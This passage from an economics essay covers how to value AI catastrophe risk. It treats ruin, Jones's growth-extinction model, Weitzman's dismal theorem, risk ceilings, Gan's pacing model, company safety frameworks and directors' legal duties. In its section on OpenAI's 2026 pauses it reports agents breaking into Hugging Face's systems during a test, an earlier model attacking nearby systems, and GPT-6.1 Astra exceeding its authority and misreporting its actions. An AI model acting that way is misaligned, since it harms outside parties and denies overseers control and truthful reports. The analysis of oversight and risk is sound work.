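Here η is relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value, and the rule assumes that it is above 1. Society should choose the set of projects that maximizes (1 + the sum of the Bs) divided by the product of the (1 + K)s. Because benefits add while costs multiply, a long list of projects can be too expensive as a whole even if each is worthwhile alone. For example, if there are many small catastrophes, and averting each one is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%, society should avert only 17 when η is 2, and only 6 when η is 4.

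Choosing which catastrophes to avert by starting with the worst and working down the list doesn't always give the best set either. In one of the paper's examples, society does best by averting two lesser catastrophes but not the worst one.

The $1,000 billion loss in the running example is about 3% of a year's US GDP. If Americans shared it equally and η were 2, it would reduce wellbeing by only about 3% more than adding up dollar losses would imply, so a government could safely add it to other costs. If the same flaw in ten models caused ten such losses at once, addition would understate the loss of wellbeing by almost a third.

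### Losses that end every later project

Now change the example so that each training run carries a 1% chance of a catastrophe from which nobody recovers. If the risks are independent, the chance that ten runs end in ruin is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%

After 100 runs, the chance of ruin is 63%. If a catastrophe only cost money, profits from other runs could help pay for it. After ruin there are no later profits, and the earlier ones are lost too.

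An average can hide this. Suppose each successful run makes society 5% richer, and a catastrophe leaves it with nothing (invented figures).

| Runs | Chance of surviving them all | Wealth if society survives | Expected wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 1.6 times today's | 1.5 times today's |
| 100 | 37% | 131 times | 48 times |
| 500 | 0.7% | 39 billion times | 260 million times |

Each run raises expected wealth by about 4%, so someone who cares only about expected wealth will always approve another. After 500 runs, society has almost certainly been destroyed, but expected wealth is enormous because there is a 0.7% chance that society has survived and become extremely rich.

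A company can include ruin in its NPV by counting the later projects it would lose. If it plans a run worth $3.0 billion every year indefinitely, the series is worth $23.0 billion at a 15% discount rate. If each run has a 1% chance of ending the series, that value falls to $21.6 billion. The owners would therefore subtract only about $0.2 billion from the value of each run for the risk to later runs.

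The 9.6% figure assumes that the risks are independent. If there is a 1% chance that all ten models share a fatal flaw, and otherwise none of them has it, the total risk is 1%. Ruin is eventually certain if the risk per run stays constant, but not necessarily if it falls. For example, if the first run carried a 1% risk and safety work halved the risk with each run after that, the total would stay below 2% however many runs there were.

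### Growth and extinction in Jones's model

Before asking how much to spend on safety, Jones asked how much risk of extinction the benefits of AI could justify. In the model of Jones (2023), in *The AI Dilemma*, AI raises everyone's consumption at a rate g for as long as society uses it, with a constant annual risk of extinction δ. Society should continue while:

g > δ × v

The number v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States today, since people value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% risk, a year of using it adds 10% of a year's consumption and carries an expected loss of 1% × 6, or 6%. As people grow richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and extra consumption does less for them. When v reaches 10, the expected loss equals the gain, and they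 should stop using AI.

How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses value. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption (a relative risk aversion of 1), then v is 6 + ln c, where c is consumption relative to today's level, and consumption must grow 55-fold before v reaches 10. If relative risk aversion is 2, wellbeing is 7 − 1/c and v is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%.

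| Relative risk aversion | Years of using AI | Final consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

At an annual risk of 2%, society should never start, because 2% × 6 is 12%, which is more than the 10% gain. Jones describes both risk figures as made up, so the model mainly shows how sharply the answer changes with its assumptions. The answer also depends on how much a person consumes. With a risk aversion of 2, v is 2.5 for someone who consumes half the average and 13 for someone who consumes twice the average, so at a 1% risk only the poorer person would want to use AI.

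In a second version of the model, society faces a single risk when it adopts AI, and the benefits then last forever. The table gives the largest risk worth taking.

| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With a risk aversion of 2, even unlimited consumption isn't worth a risk of more than 7.1%. Wellbeing is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so unlimited consumption would justify a risk of at most one in seven, or about 14%, if the alternative were no growth. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would provide half that gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk.

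Longer lives change the result far more than greater wealth does. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years in the model, and extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. People who may gain a century of life will therefore accept a much larger risk of death. Bostrom's conclusion that some people should accept risks of up to 97% depends on the same trade-off, with a far greater gain in lifespan.

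Both of Jones's versions leave out options that would make caution more attractive. In the first, growth stops when society turns AI off. Houlden (2024) extends this model on the Effective Altruism Forum by letting the economy keep growing at 2% after AI is turned off, which in one case cuts the best period of AI use from 37 years to 15. In the second, society must adopt AI now or never. If society could get the same medical advances later and more safely, a 29% risk would be much harder to justify.

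### The social discount rate and future people

Instead of the return that investors require, governments often use a social discount rate, which reflects how a society should compare costs and benefits at different times. Leaving out uncertainty, economists commonly write it as:

r = ρ + ηg

The term ρ is pure time preference, the rate at which wellbeing counts for less only because it comes later. The term ηg accounts for economic growth, since an extra dollar means less to people who will be richer. With ρ at 1%, η at 2 and g at 2%, the discount rate is 5%.

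Lowering ρ to 0.1% raises the present value of the running example's $10 billion expected harm in year 10 only from $6.1 billion to $6.7 billion. It matters much more for extinction, which also takes away every later year, and those years can't be discounted for growth if nobody is alive to be richer. If wellbeing would otherwise stay constant forever, the loss from extinction in ten years would equal 12 years of today's wellbeing at a ρ of 5%, 91 years at 1%, and 990 years at 0.1%. The loss would be infinite if ρ were zero.

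These figures include people not yet born. If only people alive today count, the loss can't exceed their remaining lives, which Bostrom assumes average about 40 years. Whether to count future people can therefore change the estimated harm far more than whether the chance of catastrophe is, say, 0.5% or 1%.

Caring more about the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk in Jones's model. With a risk aversion of 2 and unlimited consumption, a much lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen lives. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises it from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too.

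Jones gives a simpler case in which the same number of people are born every year. Doubling their lifespans doubles the number alive at any time, so someone who wants to maximise total years of life would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction. This follows only if the chance to double lifespans will never come again, since a delay would lose little of a total that includes future generations.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

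A loss can also have no finite expected value. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that this may happen whenever people have to learn about a danger from limited evidence and can't put an upper limit on the damage, a result known as the dismal theorem.

Set consumption today at 1, and let C be consumption in the distant future, after any damage. One more unit in the future is worth C^(−η) times as much as one more unit today, so it becomes extremely valuable if people are nearly destitute. The amount of consumption they should give up now for one certain extra unit later is:

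Price = β × E[C^(−η)] = β × E[e^(−ηY)]

Here β discounts future wellbeing, E means the average over all outcomes, and Y is the natural logarithm of C. If Y has a normal, bell-shaped distribution with a known mean μ and a known spread s, the price is finite:

Price = β × e^(−ημ + η²s²/2)

In practice nobody knows the spread. If people start with beliefs that weight each possible spread s in proportion to 1/s^k, and then update them on n past observations, they can never quite rule out a very large spread. Averaging over all the possible spreads turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution, which looks similar in the middle but makes extreme outcomes much more likely. With 10 degrees of freedom, a fall of at least five times the estimated spread is about 900 times as likely as under the normal distribution.

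If z is the size of the fall in Y, its probability shrinks in proportion to 1/z^(n+k), while the value of an extra unit of consumption grows as e^(ηz). Their product is:

e^(ηz) / z^(n+k)

An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the product rises without limit as z increases and the average is infinite. More evidence raises n, so the exponential overtakes the power at a larger z, but the average remains infinite for any finite amount of evidence.

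The theorem requires that people remain averse to risk as consumption approaches zero, and that consumption can fall arbitrarily close to zero. It also requires that the probability they initially assign to a spread of s falls slowly as s grows, as a power of s. If that probability falls fast enough, the price is finite.

Weitzman avoids an infinite price by setting a floor on consumption, below which people die, based on how much they would pay to avoid death. With η at 2, valuing a life at 100 years of consumption gives a floor of about 1% of today's level, where an extra unit of consumption is worth 10,000 times as much as one today. Valuing a life at 1,000 years of consumption gives a floor of about 0.1%, where an extra unit is worth a million times as much. The right value for the survival of civilisation may be far higher, and under the theorem the price rises without limit as that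 value does.

### How an assumed maximum decides the answer

The same dependence can appear without any aversion to risk. Suppose an accident causes a loss of at least 1, and that the chance of a loss greater than x is 1/xᵃ. This is a Pareto distribution, a common model of fat tails, and a lower exponent a means a fatter tail. If M is the largest loss the analyst allows, with anything greater counted as M, the expected loss is:

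Expected loss = 1 + ∫₁^M x^(−a) dx

This equals 2√M − 1 when a is 0.5, and 1 + ln M when a is 1.

| Tail exponent | Median loss | Expected loss, capped at 1,000 | Expected loss, capped at 1,000,000 | Expected loss, no cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 62 | 1,999 | Infinite |
| 1 | 2 | 7.9 | 14.8 | Infinite |
| 2 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

With an exponent of 0.5, only about 3% of losses exceed 1,000, but raising the cap from 1,000 to 1,000,000 makes the expected loss 32 times as large. Experience would help little in choosing the cap, because there is a 90% chance that none of 100 such accidents would cause a loss above 1,000,000. With an exponent of 2, raising the cap makes no practical difference, so the exponent matters as much as the cap.

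### Objections to the theorem

Nordhaus thinks an infinite price is absurd. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he imagines that the world could deflect an asteroid for $10 trillion. The assumptions about wellbeing in Weitzman's theorem would require the world to pay even if the chance of a collision were far below one in a trillion. Weitzman (2011) restates the theory for a symposium that also included Nordhaus and Pindyck, and expresses more commitment to its basic ideas than to their mathematical form. Pindyck objected at the time that no extra unit of consumption could be infinitely valuable, and that if its value is limited, a fat tail need not justify more spending than a thin one.

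Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, accepts that the infinity is easy to remove. An analyst can cap the damage, thin the tail or change how wellbeing depends on consumption. But the result is still a very large number, and it depends on which change the analyst chose, usually with little evidence. The Pareto example supports this reply, since its two caps give finite answers that differ by a factor of 32.

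Nordhaus also doubts that real tails are fat enough to make the price infinite. Data on output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 suggest a Pareto exponent of about 4 for economic disasters. Nordhaus calculates that even with an exponent of 3, relative risk aversion would have to be at least 4 for this to happen, which is higher than economists normally observe. But the estimated exponent for the very worst disasters is only 2.36. By the same calculation, a risk aversion of about 3.4 would be enough, which is within the usual range of 2 to 5 given by Martin and Pindyck. National recessions and wars are also a weak guide to a catastrophe that would affect every country at once. Nordhaus accepts that other dangers, such as "robotic enslavement", might behave worse than climate change.

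Other critics argue that the theorem doesn't settle how much people should save for the future. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, explains Horowitz and Lange's objection that an infinite value for the first unit sent to the future doesn't mean people should send everything they have. Suppose people will consume 1 unit in each of two periods, except for a 1% chance of having nothing in the second. With a relative risk aversion of 2 and no discounting, saving even a little is infinitely valuable, but the best amount to save is only about 13% of first-period consumption. If the chance of having nothing were 1 in 10,000, it would be 2.9%.

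Millner replies that this works only if people can be certain their savings will reach the future. If a policy can only make disaster less likely, the expected loss may be infinite whatever people do. In one climate calculation, the expected loss is infinite whenever risk aversion exceeds 1.5 and no policy thins the tail of the probability distribution. The reply is even stronger for extinction, because nobody would be left to use the savings.

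Millner finds the theorem's statistics less convincing. Another standard way to represent ignorance about the spread gives a thin tail instead of a fat one, and physical limits might keep temperatures from rising too far within any given period. But the expected loss can be infinite even without a fat tail. If relative risk aversion is 1 or more in the usual formula for wellbeing, any chance of zero consumption, however small, makes it infinite. Millner therefore concludes that this formula is the real weakness, and that economists need to decide how much a catastrophe matters before they can calculate anything.

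### When every choice has an infinite expected loss

Pausing, like proceeding, may have an infinite expected loss, because a rival may go ahead or models already in use may cause the catastrophe. If both losses are infinite, subtracting one from the other gives no answer, so an infinite expected loss from proceeding is not a decisive argument for a pause. A policy that halves the chance of catastrophe also appears no better than doing nothing, because half of infinity is still infinity.

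An analyst can still compare choices with infinite expected losses by capping the losses and then raising the cap. Suppose acting carries a 1% chance of an accident, pausing carries a 0.5% chance, and the losses from an accident follow the same Pareto distribution in both cases. Pausing then has half the expected loss under every cap, so it is reasonable to call it safer even though both expected losses are infinite without a cap.

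The method can fail if the dangers of acting and pausing have different tails. Suppose acting carries a 1% chance of an accident whose losses have a tail exponent of 0.5, while pausing carries a 10% chance of one with an exponent of 1.

| Largest loss allowed | Expected loss from acting | Expected loss from pausing |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| 1,000,000 | 20.0 | 1.5 |

Acting looks better under the lower cap and much worse under the higher one. Nordhaus suggests a check for such cases, using the example of how far from a fault line to build. A planner first considers earthquakes expected once a century, then once in 1,000 years, then once in 10,000. The planner can stop if the recommended distance levels off, but if it keeps growing, the answer depends on the rarest earthquake the planner happened to consider.

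Infinite gains cause the same problem. Jones finds that when relative risk aversion is 1 or less, unlimited consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction. A model that allowed both an infinite gain and an infinite loss couldn't compare them.

The expected loss to the company's owners is always finite, because limited liability caps what they can lose. If the unit of loss is $1 billion and the tail exponent is 0.5, the owners of the $200 billion company have an expected loss of about $27 billion from an accident. That figure is the same whether society's losses stop at $1,000 billion or have no limit.

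### Whether extinction is an infinite loss

Extinction is an infinite loss in Weitzman's basic formula but a finite one in Jones's model because the two assign it different levels of wellbeing. With relative risk aversion above 1, wellbeing in the usual formula falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, so extinction is infinitely bad if it counts as zero consumption. Jones sets the wellbeing of the dead at zero and that of an average living American at 6, so extinction reduces wellbeing by 6 per person for each year of life lost.

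Jones's assumption fits how people behave. They accept small risks of death for higher wages, which they wouldn't do if death were infinitely bad. Gilson reports Jones's estimate that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP at the height of the COVID pandemic, when the disease had a mortality rate of around 0.3%. People will give up a lot to avoid mass death, but not everything they have. However, Millner shows that even when each person's loss is finite, the total across a society can have no limit if a few of its members are extremely averse to risk.

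Counting future generations makes it harder to put a limit on the loss. If humanity would otherwise face a constant 0.1% annual risk of dying out from other causes, it can expect to last another 1,000 years, so extinction now would mean losing a large but finite number of years. But nobody knows what that annual risk is. If it were equally likely to be anything from zero to 1%, the small chance that it is almost zero would make humanity's expected future infinitely long. Weitzman's infinite average also came from uncertainty about a single number.

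It still seems more reasonable to treat extinction as a very large finite loss, since an infinite loss would rule out every action that had any chance of causing it. Both views would reject a training run with a 1% chance of causing extinction. The US government values a statistical life at $13.7 million, which comes to about $110,000 trillion for eight billion people. That value is meant for small risks, so the total indicates only the scale of the loss. A 1% chance of losing that much is an expected loss of $1,100 trillion, while the most generous estimate above put the training run's benefits to everyone at about $137 billion.

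The views differ when the risk is tiny. On the finite view, those benefits would justify the run if its chance of causing extinction were below about 1 in 800,000. At one in a billion, the expected loss would be $0.1 billion. On the infinite view, the benefits would not justify the run at any probability above zero.

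## Setting a risk limit before comparing returns

A company can limit the probability of a catastrophe instead of deciding how bad one would be. It excludes every plan whose chance of catastrophe is above the limit, then chooses the plan with the highest NPV from the rest. The company still has to define a catastrophe and estimate its probability. But it doesn't need to estimate the average loss, so the method works even when that average is infinite, as it can be under Weitzman's dismal theorem.

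### A total budget of 0.5%

Suppose a company will accept at most a 0.5% combined chance of catastrophe from everything it starts this year. It is considering three projects with independent risks. Project A is the training run from the running example, and B and C are smaller. All three are illustrative, and their NPVs exclude the harm from a catastrophe.

| Project | NPV | Chance of catastrophe | NPV per 0.1 points of risk |
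|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3.0 billion | 1% | $0.3 billion |
| B | $2.0 billion | 0.2% | $1.0 billion |
| C | $1.0 billion | 0.1% | $1.0 billion |

A ranks first by NPV alone, and on that basis a company with enough money and chips would do all three, at a total risk of about 1.3%. The risk limit rules out A, whose risk is twice the limit. B and C both fit within it, and together they are worth $3.0 billion, the same as A, with less than a third of the risk.

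They also leave 0.2 percentage points of the risk budget unused, which gives the company a reason to make A safer. If each $1 billion of safety work halves A's risk, as in the earlier example, $2.3 billion lowers it from 1% to 0.2%. All three projects then fit within the budget, and their total NPV after the safety work is $3.7 billion. Without a risk budget, the owners of the $200 billion company would have spent nothing on safety.

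The limit has to cover the total risk from all the company's projects. If it were 0.5% for each project, the company could get around it by splitting project A into two stages of about 0.5% each, and ten projects at the limit would carry a combined risk of 4.9%.

### The price implied by a ceiling

A company could get the same result by charging each project for its risk:

Adjusted value = NPV − P × chance of catastrophe

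P is the cost of a catastrophe in today's money. Project A fails if P is above $300 billion, and projects B and C pass if P is below $1,000 billion, so any P between those values selects the same projects as the budget. In the running example, the harm has a present value of $614 billion at a 5% discount rate, so the budget selects the same projects as a calculation that counts all the harm.

A risk limit and a price on risk don't always lead to the same choice. With a risk limit of 0.25%, the company could take on B or C but not both, and would choose B. No price on risk would lead it to choose B but not C, because both earn the same amount per unit of risk.

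When a company can reduce risk gradually by spending more, each risk ceiling implies a price per catastrophe avoided. If A's risk is p and another $1 billion would halve it, a small further reduction costs, on average, $1 billion ÷ (p × ln 2) per catastrophe avoided.

| Ceiling on A's risk | Safety spending needed | A's NPV after the spending | Implied cost of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $1.0 billion | +$2.0 billion | $290 billion |
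| 0.2% | $2.3 billion | +$0.7 billion | $720 billion |
| 0.1% | $3.3 billion | −$0.3 billion | $1,440 billion |
| 0.01% | $6.6 billion | −$3.6 billion | $14,400 billion |

The company would cancel A under any ceiling below about 0.12%. Directors can use the last column to check whether a ceiling makes sense. At the US government's value of a statistical life, $14,400 billion is equivalent to about a million deaths. If the catastrophe were human extinction, the same method would give a ceiling of about 1 in 76 million. Reducing the risk to that level would cost almost $20 billion even if safety work stayed equally effective as the risk fell, which is unlikely.

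### Limits in aviation, nuclear power and industry

The Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds* recommends that governments learn from civil nuclear power and aviation, where regulators have used numerical limits for decades. The US Federal Aviation Administration limits the chance of a catastrophic failure condition to 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses benchmarks of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for a large early release of radiation. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats an annual risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, as generally intolerable.

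The best-known proposal for AI is far looser. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives the example of a limit of 1% existential risk per company per month.

| Limit | Over one year |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic failure condition in an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours | 1 in 330,000 |
| Large early release from a US reactor | 1 in 100,000 |
| Death of a member of the British public from an industrial hazard | 1 in 10,000 |
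| Existential catastrophe caused by one AI company | 1 in 9 |

These limits apply to different harms, and the AI limit looks even weaker because its harm is by far the worst. The AI Futures Project itself calls 1% a month "enormously high" and doubts that companies could easily achieve even that.

A simple ceiling gives a company no incentive to reduce risk below it. British regulation also requires the operator to keep reducing a tolerable risk until the cost of further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An AI company could likewise apply a ceiling first and then charge the remaining projects for their expected harm.

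### Four ways to pace AI development

The AI Futures Project based its 1% limit on what it thought the United States could achieve without falling behind China. Its example covers the period from when AI can fully automate coding to when AI outperforms top experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Regulation might lower the chance to about 40%. A 40% chance spread evenly over 18 months and three companies is about 0.95% per company per month. If regulation stretched the period to 30 months, the monthly figure would be nearer 0.6%.

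The risk limit is the last and most demanding of the group's four options:

- a temporary pause in improving frontier models, during which companies could use all their computing power to serve customers
- minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research
- a rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old for AI research
- a maximum level of risk, which several outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate for each company

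Companies would have to publish the safety research they did under the second option. A company that secretly used the computing power to improve its models would then have to share the results with its rivals, so regulators wouldn't need to decide what counts as safety research.

The group considers the risk limit the best option if regulators can carry it out well, because it rewards a company for using safer methods as well as for going slowly. It expects minimum shares to gain most of their extra time early on, when the models are less dangerous. But with a risk limit, assessors could be wrong or give in to pressure from companies, and a government could use their judgments to punish a company it disliked.

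### Gan's model of a ceiling and a deadline

A government that sets a limit on risk may also want to promise that development won't fall too far behind schedule. Gan asks whether it can do both when nobody knows how productive safety research is. Gan's model covers the same 18 months as the AI Futures Project's example. It caps the combined hazard rate of three companies at 4.92% a month, or about 1.6% each, and limits the delay to any milestone to 12 months.

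The hazard rate at any time is:

Hazard = (danger of running the current model + danger of advancing) × e^(−S)

S is the stock of safety knowledge, and each increase of ln 2 (about 0.69) in S halves the hazard. In Gan's scenario, just running the final model without any safety knowledge would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, which is 57 times the ceiling. Companies would need almost six halvings to meet the ceiling.

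Gan fits the productivity of safety research to the AI Futures Project's judgments. At this "fitted" level, ordinary safety work removes 8.3% of all later danger each month, and a lab that put all its computing power into safety could halve the danger in 2.9 months. If a is productivity relative to the fitted level, the shortest time in which any policy could meet the ceiling is:

ln(2.82/0.0492) ÷ (0.236 × a) ≈ 17.2/a months

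The deadline allows 30 months. If a is below 0.57, the lab can't produce the knowledge in that time under any schedule of pauses, so the two promises are incompatible.

Gan proposes that the lab use all its computing power for safety research for 12 months, then follow the development path it would have followed anyway. The lab's computing power doubles every six months, so after a year it has four times as much. It can then follow the original path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. This policy keeps both promises if a is at least 0.69. If a is between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan can't say whether any policy keeps both.

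If a is exactly 0.69, the policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed with fitted productivity. It reduces the value of the services customers receive over five years by 13%. That percentage looks small, even though customers receive nothing for the first 30 months, because most of the value comes late, when models are better and computing power is much greater.

A private company might not survive such a long period without revenue. Anthropic spent about $14.5 billion on operations in the third quarter of 2026, excluding its donation charge and stock-based pay. At that rate, the $146.6 billion it had available would last about ten quarters. With computing power doubling every six months, the money would run out much sooner.

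Better evidence about the productivity of safety research would reduce the loss from keeping the promises. If the government could rule out productivity below the fitted level, the lab could learn for only 7.5 months and then serve customers with about 39% of its computing power. The five-year loss would fall to 4.1%, although customers would still lose about half of the first two years' value.

Gan takes the 75% risk, the 18 months and the effect of regulation behind these results from the AI Futures Project, and calls their magnitudes judgments rather than estimates. The median risk in surveys of AI researchers is only 5% to 10%. A lower starting risk wouldn't change the required productivity in the model, because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. The policy does depend on early safety research protecting later models. If half the knowledge from that research became useless by the end,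 the lab would need productivity above the fitted level.

A monthly ceiling also limits the total risk only loosely. A lab that stayed at Gan's ceiling for 30 months would have a 77% chance of causing a catastrophe. The policy's total risk is 8% because it stays well below the ceiling most of the time. A budget for total risk, like the 0.5% in the example, would limit that probability directly.

The alternatives to a ceiling set how companies use their computing power, which fixes the dates but leaves the risk uncertain. If safety research achieved nothing, the minimum shares would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points in Gan's scenario, because dangerous models would stay in use for longer. Under a ceiling, the delay is uncertain instead. If safety research were half as productive as the fitted value, the ceiling Gan simulates would cause a delay of 25 months, rising to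 52 months at a quarter of that value.

### Company safety frameworks

AI companies' safety frameworks mostly use capability thresholds instead of limits on the probability of harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts in its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that a risk limit is most directly tied to harm, but considers reliable risk estimates too hard to produce at present. A company can test whether a model can break into a computer network more easily than it can estimate the chance that the model will cause a disaster.

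OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, the framework also requires such safeguards during development. An internal group recommends what to do, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

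Reaching a threshold therefore doesn't rule out a model the way exceeding a risk ceiling would. The company adds safeguards and decides whether they are good enough. Because the framework doesn't put a number on "sufficiently", an outsider can't work out which projects it would rule out.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra, an unreleased model that wasn't involved in the incident. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet new security requirements. Axios suggested in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that no frontier lab had previously committed to slowing one of its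 own models because of cyber risk.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company expected new monitoring to add roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work.

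OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI released the model that month as GPT-6 Astra. Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests that tempted models to attack nearby systems instead of doing their task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of cases and Astra never did. These large improvements don't show how likely severe harm remains.

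Later in September, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within its authority and the other whether it reported its actions accurately (Kanchwala, 2026, *More Deceptive Than Predecessor*).

### Thresholds or commercial returns

The framework explains OpenAI's security measures for Astra fairly well, since a Critical rating requires safeguards during development, but it explains the rest of what the company did less well. The Hugging Face incident involved a model that OpenAI hadn't rated Critical, and *Path to Astra* describes the two-week pause as following that incident. Yet the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for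 two weeks*, 2026). Jain compared GPT-6.1 Astra with an earlier model, not with a published limit on risk.

Commercial motives could explain much of what OpenAI did. In the running example, delaying a finished model by two weeks would cost at most about $0.27 billion if a rival's release date were fixed. The owners of the $200 billion company have an expected loss of $1.2 billion from a catastrophe, so the delay would pay for itself if it removed about 22% of that risk. For a more valuable company, a smaller reduction would be enough. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, which would make another incident especially expensive.

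*The Price of Safety Claims*, a commentator's article, argues that the August pause was more than publicity because OpenAI gave up training time, redesigned its systems and accepted continuing monitoring costs. These look like real sacrifices. But the 20% applies only to monitored work, and the article notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much of its work is monitored. It also reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said near-term products were unaffected.

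Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost more. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, describes the model as a likely major improvement, especially at working without human help. In the running example, abandoning a finished model for good would cost $13.0 billion. But OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it went without the improvement for only a month or two. Customers would also have been reluctant to let a model work alone if it exceeded its authority and misreported what it had done.

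Safety and profit may therefore have favoured the same decisions. The evidence that a threshold controls a company's choices would be stronger if the threshold had stopped the company from releasing a model that its owners clearly stood to profit from, even after counting their own losses from a possible accident. None of OpenAI's decisions in 2026 is clearly such a case, and neither is Anthropic's six-week delay.

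### What directors may lawfully do

Company law gives directors room to adopt a risk ceiling. In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, courts normally presume that directors acted on good information, in good faith and in the honest belief that their decision was best for the company. No law requires directors to approve every project with a positive NPV, so they could reject a training run that passes the NPV test if they feared lawsuits, regulation or the loss of customers' trust.

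Directors of an ordinary company need to show some connection between their decisions and stockholders' interests. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court struck down a takeover defence that Craigslist's directors had justified by the site's community-service culture rather than by any benefit to stockholders. Directors who sacrificed profit solely to protect outsiders, and said so, would be taking a legal risk.

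A public benefit corporation such as Anthropic removes most of that risk, because its directors must balance stockholders' interests with those of outsiders and with the public benefit named in its charter. Directors meet this duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and make a decision that at least some people of sound judgment would approve. Anthropic's directors could therefore adopt the 0.5% budget openly for the public's sake.

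But the balancing duty doesn't require a ceiling on risk. A board that approved project A after weighing the danger might be equally safe in court. People outside the company can't sue to enforce the duty, and the stockholders with large enough holdings to sue may prefer the profit.

OpenAI, a public benefit corporation, has made a stricter commitment. In October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that its directors would consider only its mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. Like a risk ceiling, this puts safety before returns, but it lets the directors decide how much risk is acceptable.

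Directors must also watch for serious dangers. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a lawsuit to proceed against directors of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell, which allegedly had no board-level system for monitoring food safety before a fatal listeria outbreak. If a government wrote a risk ceiling into law, directors would have to keep the company within it, because they may not knowingly break the law even when doing so is profitable.

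### Objections to a ceiling

Nobody can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe precisely. Showing with 95% confidence, from experience alone, that a training run's risk is below 0.5% would take about 600 similar runs without a catastrophe. Aviation risk limits work partly because regulators have extensive data. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but acknowledges that the arguments can't yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors. The AI Futures Project points out that even the existing risk reports from the evaluator METR give no probabilities.

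But an NPV that includes the harm requires the same probability and the size of the loss. A risk limit requires only a judgment about whether the probability is above or below it. If assessors put B's risk anywhere from 0.05% to 0.45%, they can agree that B alone fits within the 0.5% limit, though not that B and C together do. A company can use the highest credible estimate instead of the average, but it will then reject some safe projects. The objection is strongest when the estimates fall on both sides of the limit, because the company can then only gather more evidence or choose how cautious to be.

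The limit is partly arbitrary. Under a 0.5% limit, a project with a 0.49% risk that earns almost nothing passes, while one with a 0.51% risk that would earn $100 billion fails. Calculating the price that a limit implies for a catastrophe can show that the limit was badly chosen, and charging projects for risks below the limit reduces the difference in how projects on either side of it are treated. Some arbitrariness remains, so it matters who chooses the limit. In the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), 166 experts generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone.

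A company can also rewrite its own risk limit when the limit becomes expensive to keep. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* calls the framework a "living document". The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk doesn't increase. That exception could matter most during a race, when a limit is most valuable. Still, if nobody could change a framework, nobody could correct its mistakes, and OpenAI made its rules stricter after the Hugging Face incident.

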